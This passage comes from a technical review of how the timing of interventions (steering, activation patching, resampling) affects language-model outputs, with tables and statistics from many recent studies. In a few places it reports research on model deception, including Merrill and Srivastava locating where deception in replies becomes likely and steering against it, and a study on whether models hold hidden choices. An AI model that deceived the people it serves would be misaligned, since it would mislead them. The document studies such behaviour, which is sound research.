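| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
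| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

Excluding the two extremes, the rates for question answering and mathematics are similar to those reported by Li and colleagues, who found critical windows in 17 to 42 per cent of replies. Where the change occurs depends on the task. In LastLetter the answer is often not settled until the model writes it, while in HotpotQA and GSM8k most changes occur near the middle.

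One HotpotQA question asked for an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The model then wrote "Mia", the start of the name of Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and from there nearly every ending gave Mia Sara as the answer. The model later made a second error, about a film, but this did not change the answer because the first error had already settled it. The end of the reply alone would show that the model was almost certain of its answer, but not that at the first token no answer had a probability above about 40 per cent.

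Some changes came at tokens that look unimportant. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer changed when the model opened a parenthesis to add a detail that the solution didn't need. Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if replacing it leads to a very different outcome. They found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there. A low token probability therefore doesn't indicate a fork, although a very high one rules out a large fork. In a physics question, the outcome settled on one answer when the model wrote "9", which had a probability of 54 per cent, against 29 per cent for "8".

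The change-point method has two weaknesses. First, on nearly flat curves, the software magnified small fluctuations and detected changes that weren't there. Bigelow and colleagues countered this by adding noise and adjusting the settings by hand. Second, a curve that plots distance from the starting distribution can hide a change. If three answers are equally likely at the start, a distribution with all its weight on A is as far from the start as one with all its weight on B, so a switch from A to B leaves the curve flat. Plotting the share of each answer separately avoids this.

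### Fewer samples for the same curve

The analysis generated about a million tokens per reply, which cost about two dollars with GPT-3.5. Using 10 to 20 endings per candidate gave nearly the same number of change points as using 30. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost further by using the fact that neighbouring positions usually have almost the same outcome distribution.

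They first tested whether the small fluctuations in these curves are real. Using two models with 8 billion parameters and 100 MMLU questions, they sampled 200 endings per candidate token, or 1,000 for two of the questions. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as sampling error would. With enough endings, the curves became smooth except at a few forks. Most tokens therefore hardly affect the outcome, even when a plot based on 20 endings seems to jump at every word.

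Their method finds the change points, divides the reply at them, and averages the counts from neighbouring positions within each segment, giving the nearest positions the most weight. With 30 endings sampled at every token, the result was as accurate as an unsmoothed estimate that used 7.3 times as many endings. With 5 endings, the factor was 22.1. When they sampled only at every fourth token, the factor fell to 3.3 with 30 endings and to 5 with 5 endings, and smoothing gave no gain with 100 endings.

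These factors describe the average error over a whole reply, most of which is flat. The gain was about fifteenfold within flat segments and about fourfold around forks. It disappeared at larger forks, and smoothing made the estimate slightly worse at the largest, where the distribution moved by more than 0.2 in total variation distance. On the questions used to develop the method, its 90 per cent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 per cent of the time. Pooling is therefore a good way to establish that most of a reply is flat, but planning an intervention at a fork still requires many fresh samples there.

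Sampling at wider intervals also increases the error. With 30 endings, the error around forks rose from 0.067 at a spacing of 4 tokens to 0.094 at 8 and 0.159 at 16, then levelled off because the estimate had missed the fork entirely. Merrill and Srivastava use fewer samples by running a binary search for the point where the probability of deception passes 50 per cent, then adding cuts around the largest jump. This works well if the curve crosses 50 per cent once, but if it crosses several times, the search may find any of the crossings.

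### Scoring the answer without finishing the reply

An approach that takes less compute is to stop the model partway and make it answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses this method and finds that about half of all reasoning tokens come after the last change in the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a classifier trained on the model's internal states fired at the corresponding point, or within a few steps after it, in more than 90 per cent of replies in most settings.

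Zhang and colleagues do without generated answers altogether. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate the probability that the model would continue from the current position with a sentence such as "Verdict: yes", and the same for "no". They then track the difference

δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88 per cent of the probability that the two answers share. The commitment time is the first position at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ keeps the same sign until the model states that answer. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the stated answer.

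In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters filled in a five-line template, usually to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. The average lead was 17 to 31 tokens, in replies of about 37 to 54 tokens. A replication with stricter control of the output format found a lead of 3.5 to 13.7 tokens. The original parity template makes the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a lead of three or four tokens may show only that δ settles once the parity is in the text. The method tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On a task comparing two sums, the model also committed early to eight wrong answers.

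The commitment time can be identified only afterwards. In the basic parity task, δ changed sign more than four times per reply on average. A simple rule applied during generation stopped as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction and had kept its sign for three tokens. It predicted the final answer correctly in 51 to 52 per cent of replies on the three parity tasks, which is about chance. Rules tuned on other replies from the same task were correct in 90 to 100 per cent of replies.

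A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop reasoning now, while a resampled answer shows what it would say after finishing. The Qwen model answered every parity question correctly, so resampling would probably have shown the outcome as settled from the first token, even while δ was still changing sign. This difference helps explain why published estimates of when a model commits to an answer vary so widely. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once its forced answer stays correct from then on, and finds that this happens near the end of the reasoning. Resampling is the more direct way to predict how a reply will turn out if nobody intervenes.

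### Choices that the model has not made yet

An even split between two answers under resampling does not show that the model has already made a hidden choice in each run. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose one of ten options secretly and to reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks which option it chose.

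The tokens so far determine the model's state after "DONE", so every run with the same tokens has the same state. If the model's later report is option 3 in one run and option 7 in another, the difference arose after "DONE", when the sampling rule picked different tokens. The shared state may make option 7 more likely than option 3, but it does so equally in all runs. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating the later report as evidence of an earlier choice.

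Shkolnikov tested this on the open-weight models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt only asked for a secret choice, the later answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt stated the choice ("Your secret choice for this game is index 8"), the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When the sampling rule had picked an option and it appeared in the text, the later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. The models kept to a choice reliably only after it had entered the context.

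Without steering, runs with identical text up to a given position also share the same cache and the same probabilities for what comes next. If the outcomes are evenly split at that position, there is no hidden decision to overwrite, so an early intervention has to change the shared probabilities. Steering is an exception because adding a vector in one run but not another can make their caches differ even when the words are identical. In principle, the steered run can then carry a choice that its text doesn't show.

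The model's internal states contain some information about those probabilities. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, trained a linear predictor to estimate the outcome distribution of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from its state at a single token. The predictor's error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for one that used a different model's state on the same text and 0.85 for always guessing the most common answer. The Llama state therefore seems to contain information about likely outcomes that the other model's state lacks. The test covered only ten word problems, but it suggests a way to estimate *V* without generating any endings.

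### Settled outcomes and stronger pushes

An outcome is settled when the model will nearly always reach it without intervention. Resampling can't show that an intervention could no longer change the outcome, because none of the resampled endings includes one. In the previous section's system with two stable states, the outcome without intervention was certain from the start, but a small push at any of the first twelve steps reversed it.

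Zur and colleagues compared when an answer becomes settled with when steering can change it. In one example, the Llama model had to work out the profit or loss on a book. At token 114 it wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution moved sharply from the correct answer, a 3 per cent profit, to a 3 per cent loss. They then steered the model towards the correct answer, starting at each position in turn and continuing to the end of the reply. Steering often worked when it started before token 114 and almost never when it started later. Across positions, steering success correlated with the probability that the model would have given the target answer without steering (correlation 0.57, both on logarithmic scales).

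Starting earlier also meant steering more tokens, but that advantage shrinks gradually, so it can't explain a sudden drop at one token. The result is good evidence that settling reduced this vector's effect in this reply, but weak evidence for a general rule. The study covered four questions, used one steering method and drew ten endings per position, which gives a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

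Experiments with other interventions show that the effect depends heavily on the kind and size of the intervention. Zhang and colleagues steered the Qwen model along a direction that predicts δ. At the highest strength, δ moved by 0.115 on average in the intended direction, while the average distance to the point where the answer would flip was about 2.58. No final answer changed. Because the shift covered less than a twentieth of the distance, the experiment doesn't show whether steering along this direction can change the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with the answer from the model's internal states changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 per cent of cases for one model and task. A model can therefore depend on an answer signal that is already present.

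Steering also may not work even when the outcome is still open. Merrill and Srivastava steered a 7-billion-parameter model for 50 tokens, starting just before the sentence at which deception became much more likely. The average rate of deception across their five situations fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. They regard this reduction as a lower bound on what stronger steering could achieve, because the model can still turn to deception after the steering stops. They didn't apply the same steering elsewhere in the reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the position they chose was better than any other.

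## Testing the same intervention at different positions

In a timing sweep, researchers repeat one intervention, starting it at a different point in generation each time, and compare how the replies end. Merrill and Srivastava's experiment lacked this comparison.

### Running a timing sweep

1. Choose a set of prompts and a final outcome to measure, such as a correct answer or a refusal.
2. Let the model answer each prompt without intervention, and keep these replies as base texts.
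3. Fix the vector, the layer, the strength and the number of tokens to steer.
4. Cut each base text at the first onset, steer for the fixed number of tokens, and let the model finish without steering.
5. Do the same at the other onsets, using the same base texts.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with random vectors of the same length.
7. At each onset, subtract the effect of the random vectors from the effect of the real one.

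When comparing starting positions, the duration has to stay fixed because an intervention that runs to the end of the reply covers more tokens if it starts earlier. The number of tokens covered also has to be considered for interventions on the prompt. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) separates the results for steering at every token, at all prompt tokens, and at only the last prompt token.

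Experimenters have to test the random vectors at every onset because a model may be easier to disturb at some positions than at others. Von Recum and colleagues, for example, found that altering a model's reasoning did more damage early on. An experimenter who tests random vectors at only one onset can mistake general fragility at the start of a reply for a special effect of the real vector at that position.

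A late onset also leaves less of the reply to influence. If the software caps the length of replies, the cap should count from the onset, so that the model has the same token limit after each intervention. Some replies will end before a late onset. If a share *s* of replies is still running and steering raises their success rate by *g*, the gain over all prompts is only *sg*. For example, a gain of 50 percentage points among the 30% of replies still running becomes 15 points over all prompts. Counting only the running replies introduces a different bias, since prompts with long replies may be harder or easier than the rest. It is safer to compare all onsets on the same prompts, those whose base texts reach the latest onset.

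Averages can hide changes in both directions. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), stronger steering often changed more answers, but some improved and others got worse. Suppose that among *n* questions, *b* answers change from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong. The net gain is (*b*−*c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b*−*c*)²/*n*) / *n*

If 30 of 256 questions improve and 20 get worse, the net gain is 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance. The same formula works for comparing two onsets, with *b* and *c* counting the questions that only one of them gets right. If 20 per cent of questions fall into these two groups and the true difference is 5 points, an experimenter needs about 620 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. An onset chosen because it scored best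 also needs a second test on new questions.

### Starting a chain of thought with one feature

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a sweep of this kind. The goal was to make a model reason step by step (write a "chain of thought") when the prompt tells it to give only the answer.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They ran 1,000 GSM8K word problems with a step-by-step prompt and with an answer-only prompt. They then picked the features whose activity at the first generation step differed most between the two, and kept those that improved answers when steered. To steer a feature, they raised its input *a* to

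*a* + α · mean(|*a*|)

and converted the features back into an internal vector both with and without this change. They added only the difference between the two vectors to the residual stream, because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect and its errors would otherwise enter the model.

In the main experiment, they steered one feature of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19, with α at 15, for the first generation step only.

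| Condition | Correct on GSM8K | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only prompt | 24.5% | 17 |
| Answer-only prompt, random feature steered | 26.1% | 29 |
| Answer-only prompt, reasoning feature steered | 73.3% | 83 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 79.3% | 234 |

The random figure is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so chance can't explain the gap of 47 points. The control isn't perfectly matched, because the formula scales each push by the feature's usual activity, and a random feature may have received a smaller push than the chosen one. The effect outlasted the steering, since the model wrote about 80 more tokens before it finished. The effect also depended on the task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which step-by-step prompting didn't help this model, accuracy hardly changed (28.7 per cent without steering and 28.2 with it).

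He et al. then moved the single steered step later in the reply. When they steered one feature, accuracy dropped sharply once they moved past the first step and soon approached the unsteered level. When they steered the ten highest-ranked features together, the effect weakened gradually. They conclude that one feature can trigger reasoning at the start, but sustaining it depends on several.

The start may matter because the first token affects whether the model reasons before answering. In one example, the unsteered model's most likely first tokens were "$", "16" and "12", which all begin an answer. With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", as in "Let's". Steering applied later has to make the model start reasoning after it has begun to state a result. As a further control, prefilling "Let" without steering would show how much of the gain comes from the first word alone.

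Some of the decline comes from replies that had already ended when steering began. He et al. note that some direct answers stop after about three tokens, so steering that starts at the fourth can't affect them. But this can't explain why steering one feature lost its effect faster than steering ten. Neither condition has any steering before the onset, so the same replies have ended in both by then. Steering ten features still produced gains at later steps, which shows that at least some replies could still change.

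The contrast between one feature and ten could also be due to the size of the push. At the same α, ten features together usually make a larger push than one, and a larger push may work for longer whatever features it contains. The experimenters also chose the features from the model's states at the first step, which favoured that step. The sweep is therefore good evidence that this feature has to act at the start of an answer-only reply, but it doesn't establish that reasoning in general becomes harder to trigger at the second token.

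### Matching the strength to the position

A steering strength that is harmless at one position can make the text incoherent at another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same type of steering vector to four sets of tokens and looked for the smallest strength that made most replies incoherent for each set.

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
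|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering all of Gemma's prompt tokens breaks its output at a strength of 5, while steering only the last one doesn't break it until 50. An experimenter who compares the two at 5 may therefore conclude that the last token has little influence. At 50, steering the whole prompt produces only nonsense.

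The number of steered tokens doesn't fully explain these limits. Steering every generated token was as tolerable as steering the last prompt token alone, even though it covered up to 32 positions, the maximum reply length in this experiment. The limits for generated tokens might be lower in longer replies, where damage has more time to build up.

A sweep at one fixed strength measures leverage. Someone choosing where to steer also needs to know how large an effect steering at each position can have before the text breaks down. Measuring this requires testing a range of strengths at every onset and comparing the onsets at settings that spoil the same share of replies. Klerings and colleagues found that more random sampling had no consistent effect on how often steered text broke down, so changing the sampling rule isn't a reliable way around this limit.

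Even a calibrated strength is an average over prompts. Gao and colleagues recorded the strength at which a target concept first appeared in each reply. Two prompts could require similar changes to the model's internal states, yet the concept could first appear at very different strengths (the correlation was −0.03). In a sweep over a handful of prompts, differences between prompts can therefore look like differences between positions.

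### Patching across positions and layers

Activation patching doesn't require choosing a strength, because the replacement state comes from a real run of the model. In a full sweep, the experimenter copies one state at a time from a clean run, where the model answers correctly, into the same position and layer of a corrupted run, where it doesn't, until every position and layer has been tested. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes such a sweep for a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The sweep covers *n* + 9 positions for a prompt of *n* tokens, including the six internal reasoning steps.

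A common score is the share of the lost performance that a patch restores:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the average logit of the right answer in that type of run. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. *Reason to Rote* (2025) used this score to study memorised and calculated answers to addition problems, and found that the last prompt token had the most influence.

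A high score shows that the patched state was sufficient, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be spread over many positions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a large Qwen model's performance on a counting task depended on whether 100 filler tokens were animal names or Fibonacci numbers. Moving the state of a single token from the animal run into the Fibonacci run recovered none of the difference, so a sweep that tested only single tokens would have missed the effect. Moving the states of the whole filler passage recovered over 90 per cent of the difference at layers 0 to 30, but made performance worse from layer 70 on.

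A patch has two positions, one in the run that supplies the state and one in the run that receives it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) divided a chain of thought into quarters and found that patches taken from the first quarter succeeded most often and those from the last quarter least often. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserted states from each reasoning token at a fixed position, right after "The answer is", and pooled the results by part of speech to reduce noise. Both experiments show where useful information comes from, but an experimenter has to vary the receiving position to find out when an intervention works.

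### When the information has a second copy

A state can contain information that the model never reads from it. Ma and Rui (2026) showed this with rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?*. They gave models a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the models wrote a second line to rhyme with it. In large models from three families, a simple classifier could often predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break.

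Replacing the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, while patching the last word of the first line worked well. These models apparently attend to the rhyme word itself while writing the second line, which makes the rhyme information at the line break redundant.

In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. At layer 33, a patch at the line break gave the new rhyme in 63 per cent of samples. The best position for an intervention can therefore depend on its layer, because patching the original word has little effect after the rhyme information has moved to the line break.

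The 63 per cent comes from 100 samples, but these cover only five pairs of prompts, with rates between 40 and 90 per cent. Ma and Rui therefore resampled whole pairs, which gave an uncertainty interval of 48 to 78 per cent. Treating the samples as independent would give about 54 to 72. They also found that patching any single attention head at the line break did not change the rhyme. Patching three together had almost no effect, but patching five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of samples, so backup routes can hide an effect across attention heads as well as across positions in the text.

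### Does an early commitment resist correction?

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) argues that small transformers commit to an answer early and that no later layer corrects it, a pattern it calls prolepsis. One experiment used a verse whose last line had to rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and injected a feature for "around" at each of the prompt's 31 tokens in turn. The probability of "around" as the next word was 0.457 when the injection was at the last token and stayed near 0.00000005 when it was at any earlier one.

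The effect peaked at the last prompt token in 70 per cent of the 136 combinations of verse and injected word, but in 98 of the 136 the injected word remained less likely than one in a million. The model computes the next word from the last prompt token, and the sweep measured that next word, so a peak there would be expected even without any planning. The first version of Jacopin's paper presented the result as a replication of earlier work at Anthropic, which had found a planning site at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a July 2026 correction, the line break has no causal effect in these smaller models.

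To test whether the commitment could be reversed, Jacopin injected the feature for "around" from layer 22 on and a competing feature, for "back", at layers 23 to 25. Even when the competing injection was twice as strong as the first, the probability of "back" reached only 0.000014, while the probability of "around" rose from 0.457 to 0.509. Jacopin concludes that the commitment is irrevocable.

This is weak evidence. The experiment used one pair of words, and the push towards "around" was still acting in the layers where "back" competed with it. It therefore shows only that one push was stronger than another, not that a decision survives after the intervention stops. Both pushes also acted on the same token, so the experiment didn't test corrections later in the text.

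A second experiment, in Llama 3.2 1B, replaced the subject of a factual prompt, as in the Louvre example earlier. The patch changed 22.5 per cent of predictions at layers 0 to 3, 17.6 per cent at layers 8 to 11, and none of 596 at layers 12 to 15. Jacopin takes this as a sign that the fact is fixed by layer 12. It could equally mean that the necessary information has moved from the subject to the last token by then, as the rhyme moved to the line break in Gemma. A patch at the last token might still change the answer.

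### The same position in different models

Steering a model at the exact token that decides its answer may not work. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model wrote a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They replayed each solution word for word and intervened only at the position where the model chose the wrong sign. In five models and two kinds of problem, most of these choices formed in the last quarter of the layers.

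The researchers then subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream at that position. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in integration problems. The rate was 24 to 70 per cent in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, depending on the model and the type of problem. In Phi-4 it could be as low as 4 per cent, although the researchers had located the decision there just as clearly. Phi-4 wrote the sign through about 15 layers instead of a few, and its logit margin for the sign was typically 17.8, which was too large for a subtraction that worked in the other models to overcome.

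Random directions and pushes at other layers had no comparable effect. Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the test cases, and 23 of the 29 predictions held. The same push also turned some correct minus signs into errors. In Llama, it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, as expected if the direction simply favours plus. Someone using the push to repair mistakes would still need to know which signs were wrong.

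Steering can also work when a standard method can't read the model's likely answer from its intermediate states. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared that method with vectors that make a model perform a task, such as putting a word into the past tense. Steering worked but the answer wasn't readable in 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, and the reverse happened in only 3. Reading a state is therefore an unreliable way to predict whether intervening on it will work.

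### Scoring a whole reply

Most of these patching tests score a single word. That doesn't work for a property such as writing in verse, which is spread over the whole reply. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request for prose and a request for verse, and save both replies. They then run the prose prompt, replace the output *z* of one attention head with its value from the verse prompt, and compute

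log *P*(verse reply) − log *P*(prose reply)

where both probabilities are those of the complete saved replies, given the prose prompt and the patched head. A high score means that the head pushes the model towards verse.

The method only has to match positions in the prompts, so it works even though the two replies diverge after the first word. It also needs no judge to rate a new reply after each patch. With 50 prompt pairs per task, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked the heads for refusal, flattery and verse, and steered the highest-ranked ones. When they steered only a small share of the heads, choosing them by this ranking worked better than choosing them at random or by how well a classifier could detect the property from them. After a patch, a model may write something unlike either saved reply, so they had another model judge the text that steering produced.

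This experiment searched for the best heads and steered only at prompt positions. The same score could be used to compare timings by patching one group of heads at successive positions in a reply. Both saved endings would then have to continue the same base text, because once the model has written two lines of prose, it can no longer produce a reply entirely in verse.

### Different windows for different attributes

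The most complete comparison of positions comes from image generation. Some image models generate a picture the way language models generate text, as a sequence of tokens, with each token covering a small patch. The main model in *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026), Janus-Pro, generates 576 tokens in rows from top to bottom. Huang generated pictures from pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as "a red car" and "a blue car", copied the internal states for a stretch of tokens from one run into the other, and checked whether the attribute changed.

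The table gives the number of tokens, counted from the start, that had to be patched before the attribute changed in half the cases.

| Attribute | Tokens patched | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 48 | 24–352 |
| Position | 84 | 72–168 |
| Size | 163 | 128–327 |
| Colour | 186 | 156–220 |
| Material | 232 | 184–402 |

When every patch starts at the first token, a patch that ends later is also longer, so this measure mixes timing with duration. Huang therefore compared two windows of 144 tokens each. Moving the patch from the first window to the second raised the success rate for colour and size from 29 to 58 per cent and lowered it for number and position from 62 to 52 per cent. The best window seems to depend on the attribute, but the evidence is imprecise. The two changes differ by 39 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 78, based on 10 to 12 pairs per attribute.

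The controls varied the content and the position of the patch separately. Copying the states for the whole picture changed the colour in 23 of 24 cases. The colour changed in 5 cases when the states came from a pair of prompts that differed in size instead of colour, and in 2 when the colour states were copied for only the first few tokens. A classifier could identify the colour from the internal states 67 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance, but adding a colour direction to the earliest tokens overrode a conflicting prompt no more often than adding a random direction did. Adding the colour direction throughout the picture nearly always overrode the prompt.

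In images, each token's position in the sequence corresponds to a place in the picture, so a window for colour might only reflect where the object is. Huang tested this by moving the object up or down, and the most important rows partly moved with it. Text has no such fixed layout, so these token counts don't transfer to language models.

Huang then used the windows to repair pictures that didn't match their prompts. The method identifies which attribute is wrong and adjusts 16 tokens in its window. On a test with 280 prompts, this raised accuracy from 24.6 to 46.8 per cent. The same number of adjustments gave 43.6 per cent at the start of the sequence, 40.7 at random positions, 29.3 in the middle and 23.2 near the end. On the 40 prompts that tested only colour, random positions did best, and the middle did no better than the start, contrary to what the patching results would suggest. Most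 of the benefit in this test came from avoiding late windows, and matching the window to the attribute added only about 3 points over always intervening at the start.

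## How long a brief intervention lasts, and what carries it

Experiments suggest that steering only the first token or two of a reply is enough for some features, such as the format of an answer, just as an early intervention usually sufficed for Huang's images. A feature that is determined repeatedly during a reply, such as whether the model double-checks its work, needs repeated steering. It is less clear whether the altered internal states or the altered words carry the effect of a brief intervention forward, because few experiments separate the two.

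### Steering only the first tokens

Zhu and Zhu's brief intervention, Prefix Steering, acts at the last prompt token. A longer version also covers the first four generated tokens.

Zhu and Zhu tested both versions on Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, to write positively and to write politely. In the other two, the model solved competition mathematics problems and had to end with "The answer is" and the answer, which one task required in a box (made with a typesetting command) and the other in plain text. For the control score, another language model judged whether each reply showed the desired behaviour. The capability score was accuracy on the mathematics problems for the two formatting tasks, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for the other three. They picked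 the layer and strength that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's capability score.

Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept most of the control that came from steering every token, and it reduced accuracy less. Steering one token generally preserved more capability, while steering five gave stronger control. In some settings, steering every token still gave the strongest control. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, Zhu and Zhu also tried schedules that fade gradually and two that adjust the strength at every token. None consistently beat steering a short prefix on both control and accuracy.

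The comparison has two limitations. The strengths for ordinary vector addition were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the model's internal vectors, so the best strength for either method may lie between two of those values. The judge also gave each reply a single label, so a polite opening could earn the label "polite" even if the effect had gone by the last sentence.

The formatting tasks don't have the second problem, because the judge looked only at the last line, after reasoning that could run to thousands of tokens. To compute the steering vector, Zhu and Zhu averaged the states at the last prompt token over 50 problems with the format instruction and subtracted the average for the same problems without it, so adding the vector imitates the state of a model that has just read the instruction. Steering worked better than a written instruction for plain answers, and the written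 instruction worked well for boxed ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so a request for plain text has to override that tendency.

The formatting result doesn't show how the push still affects the last line after the reasoning. The model may have used the altered cache entries when it wrote that line, or the first words of the reasoning may have hinted at the format. Zhu and Zhu don't rule out either explanation.

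### How one token can stand in for several

Zhu and Zhu prove that one edited state can replace an extra prompt word. The edit changes both the attention weight and the value of an existing token. Suppose a later token gives relative weights of 2 to the last prompt token and 1 to an extra instruction word. Without the extra word, steering can produce the same output by raising the last prompt token's weight to 3 and changing its value to two thirds of its old value plus one third of the extra word's value. One vector can make both changes if some direction changes the token's attention score without changing its value.

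The same vector keeps working for other later tokens if their queries differ only in directions that don't change these relative weights. In a head with 128 dimensions, those directions span at least 126. Longer instructions and more steered positions add conditions, and in the OLMo model the mismatch between steering and prompting tended to grow with both.

A related result gives the exchange rate between strength and duration. Let *r* be the steering vector, *W* the matrix that turns states into values, and *w*ₛ the total attention weight on a set of steered positions. Adding λ*r* at all of them changes the head's output by about

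λ *w*ₛ *Wr*

Adding β*r* at a single position with weight *w*ⱼ changes it by about β*w*ⱼ*Wr*. The two are equal when

β = λ *w*ₛ / *w*ⱼ

If ten steered positions have a total attention weight of 0.20 and one of them has a weight of 0.05, steering that position alone requires four times the strength to match the effect of steering all ten. If the ten had equal weights, it would require ten times the strength.

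The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, but the vector also changes the keys, which changes the weights. Zhu and Zhu prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to *c*, the change in attention score from adding *r* once. If *c* is zero, the match is exact. If *c* is 0.1, the combined weight on the ten positions rises from 0.20 to 0.216. The weight on the single position, which receives four times the push, rises from 0.05 to 0.073. The single push then contributes 4 × 0.073 = 0.29 units of *Wr*, about a third more than the 0.22 from the ten positions. If *c* is −0.1, it contributes about a quarter less than they do.

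The strength a push at one token needs to match continuous steering also differs between heads and between later tokens. Continuous steering affects more positions as the reply grows, so no fixed push at one token can match it throughout. In OLMo, Zhu and Zhu compared steering at 128 positions with steering at one. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the smallest average difference in attention output. They didn't use it to choose strengths for the behavioural tests, because a push that matches full steering may also reproduce its damage to capability.

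### When the first word is not enough

In an earlier study, almost the same schedule as one-token Prefix Steering mostly failed. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model towards another language, safe or unsafe content, and formal or informal style. They computed a separate vector for each generation step and added it to the outputs of the attention heads.

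Steering only the first step almost never changed the language of the reply. In one example, a user asked in English for two types of desert biome. The steered model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". The steering had changed the first token as intended, but the English prompt made an English continuation more likely after it. In the leverage formula, the steering raised the probability of a token *w* with a low *V*(*w*), the chance of an Italian reply after that token.

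Steering every step at a strength of 1 produced a fluent Italian answer, but a strength of 4 produced Italian words that made no sense together. Fading the strength linearly to zero kept most of the effect and harmed fluency less, although the best strength still depended on the property being steered.

Dynamic Activation Composition, the method that Scalena and colleagues proposed, sets the strength afresh at each token. It computes the next-token probabilities twice, as *p* without steering and as *q* with a strong push, and sets

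α = min(Σ *p*(*w*) ln(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)), 2)

where the sum covers the most likely tokens under either distribution. Suppose there are only two candidates, one English and one Italian. If the model gives the English word a probability of 0.9 without steering and 0.2 with it, α is 1.15. If several Italian words are already in the text, the Italian candidate might have a probability of 0.9 without steering and 0.95 with it, and α is only 0.02.

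In the experiments, the strength generally dropped sharply after the first few tokens, once the reply contained a few complete words in the new language. By Scalena and colleagues' definition, *p* comes from running the unsteered model on the words so far. The drop therefore suggests that a few clear words can keep the reply in that language without edited states, even though the single ambiguous word "Due" could not. This may be one reason to steer five tokens instead of one, although the two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of vector.

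Verb tense is tied to particular words, and steering a single token in the middle of a sentence can be enough to change it. In the snowing example, Klerings and colleagues needed to steer only the token before the verb. When they steered the prompt instead, they had to steer every verb token in the sentence the model was to repeat. Steering only the last of these verb tokens, or only the last token of the prompt, changed nothing.

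In their larger experiment, steering for longer than necessary often changed the topic of a sentence as well as its tense. With steering at every step, 94 to 96 per cent of open-ended sentences were well formed and had the target tense. But one prompt that normally produced a sentence about the sun setting over the ocean produced, when steered towards the present tense, a sentence whose speaker was a 25-year-old vegetarian introducing themselves. The topic shifted less in the two tasks where examples in the prompt constrained the content.

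### A decision that returns at every paragraph

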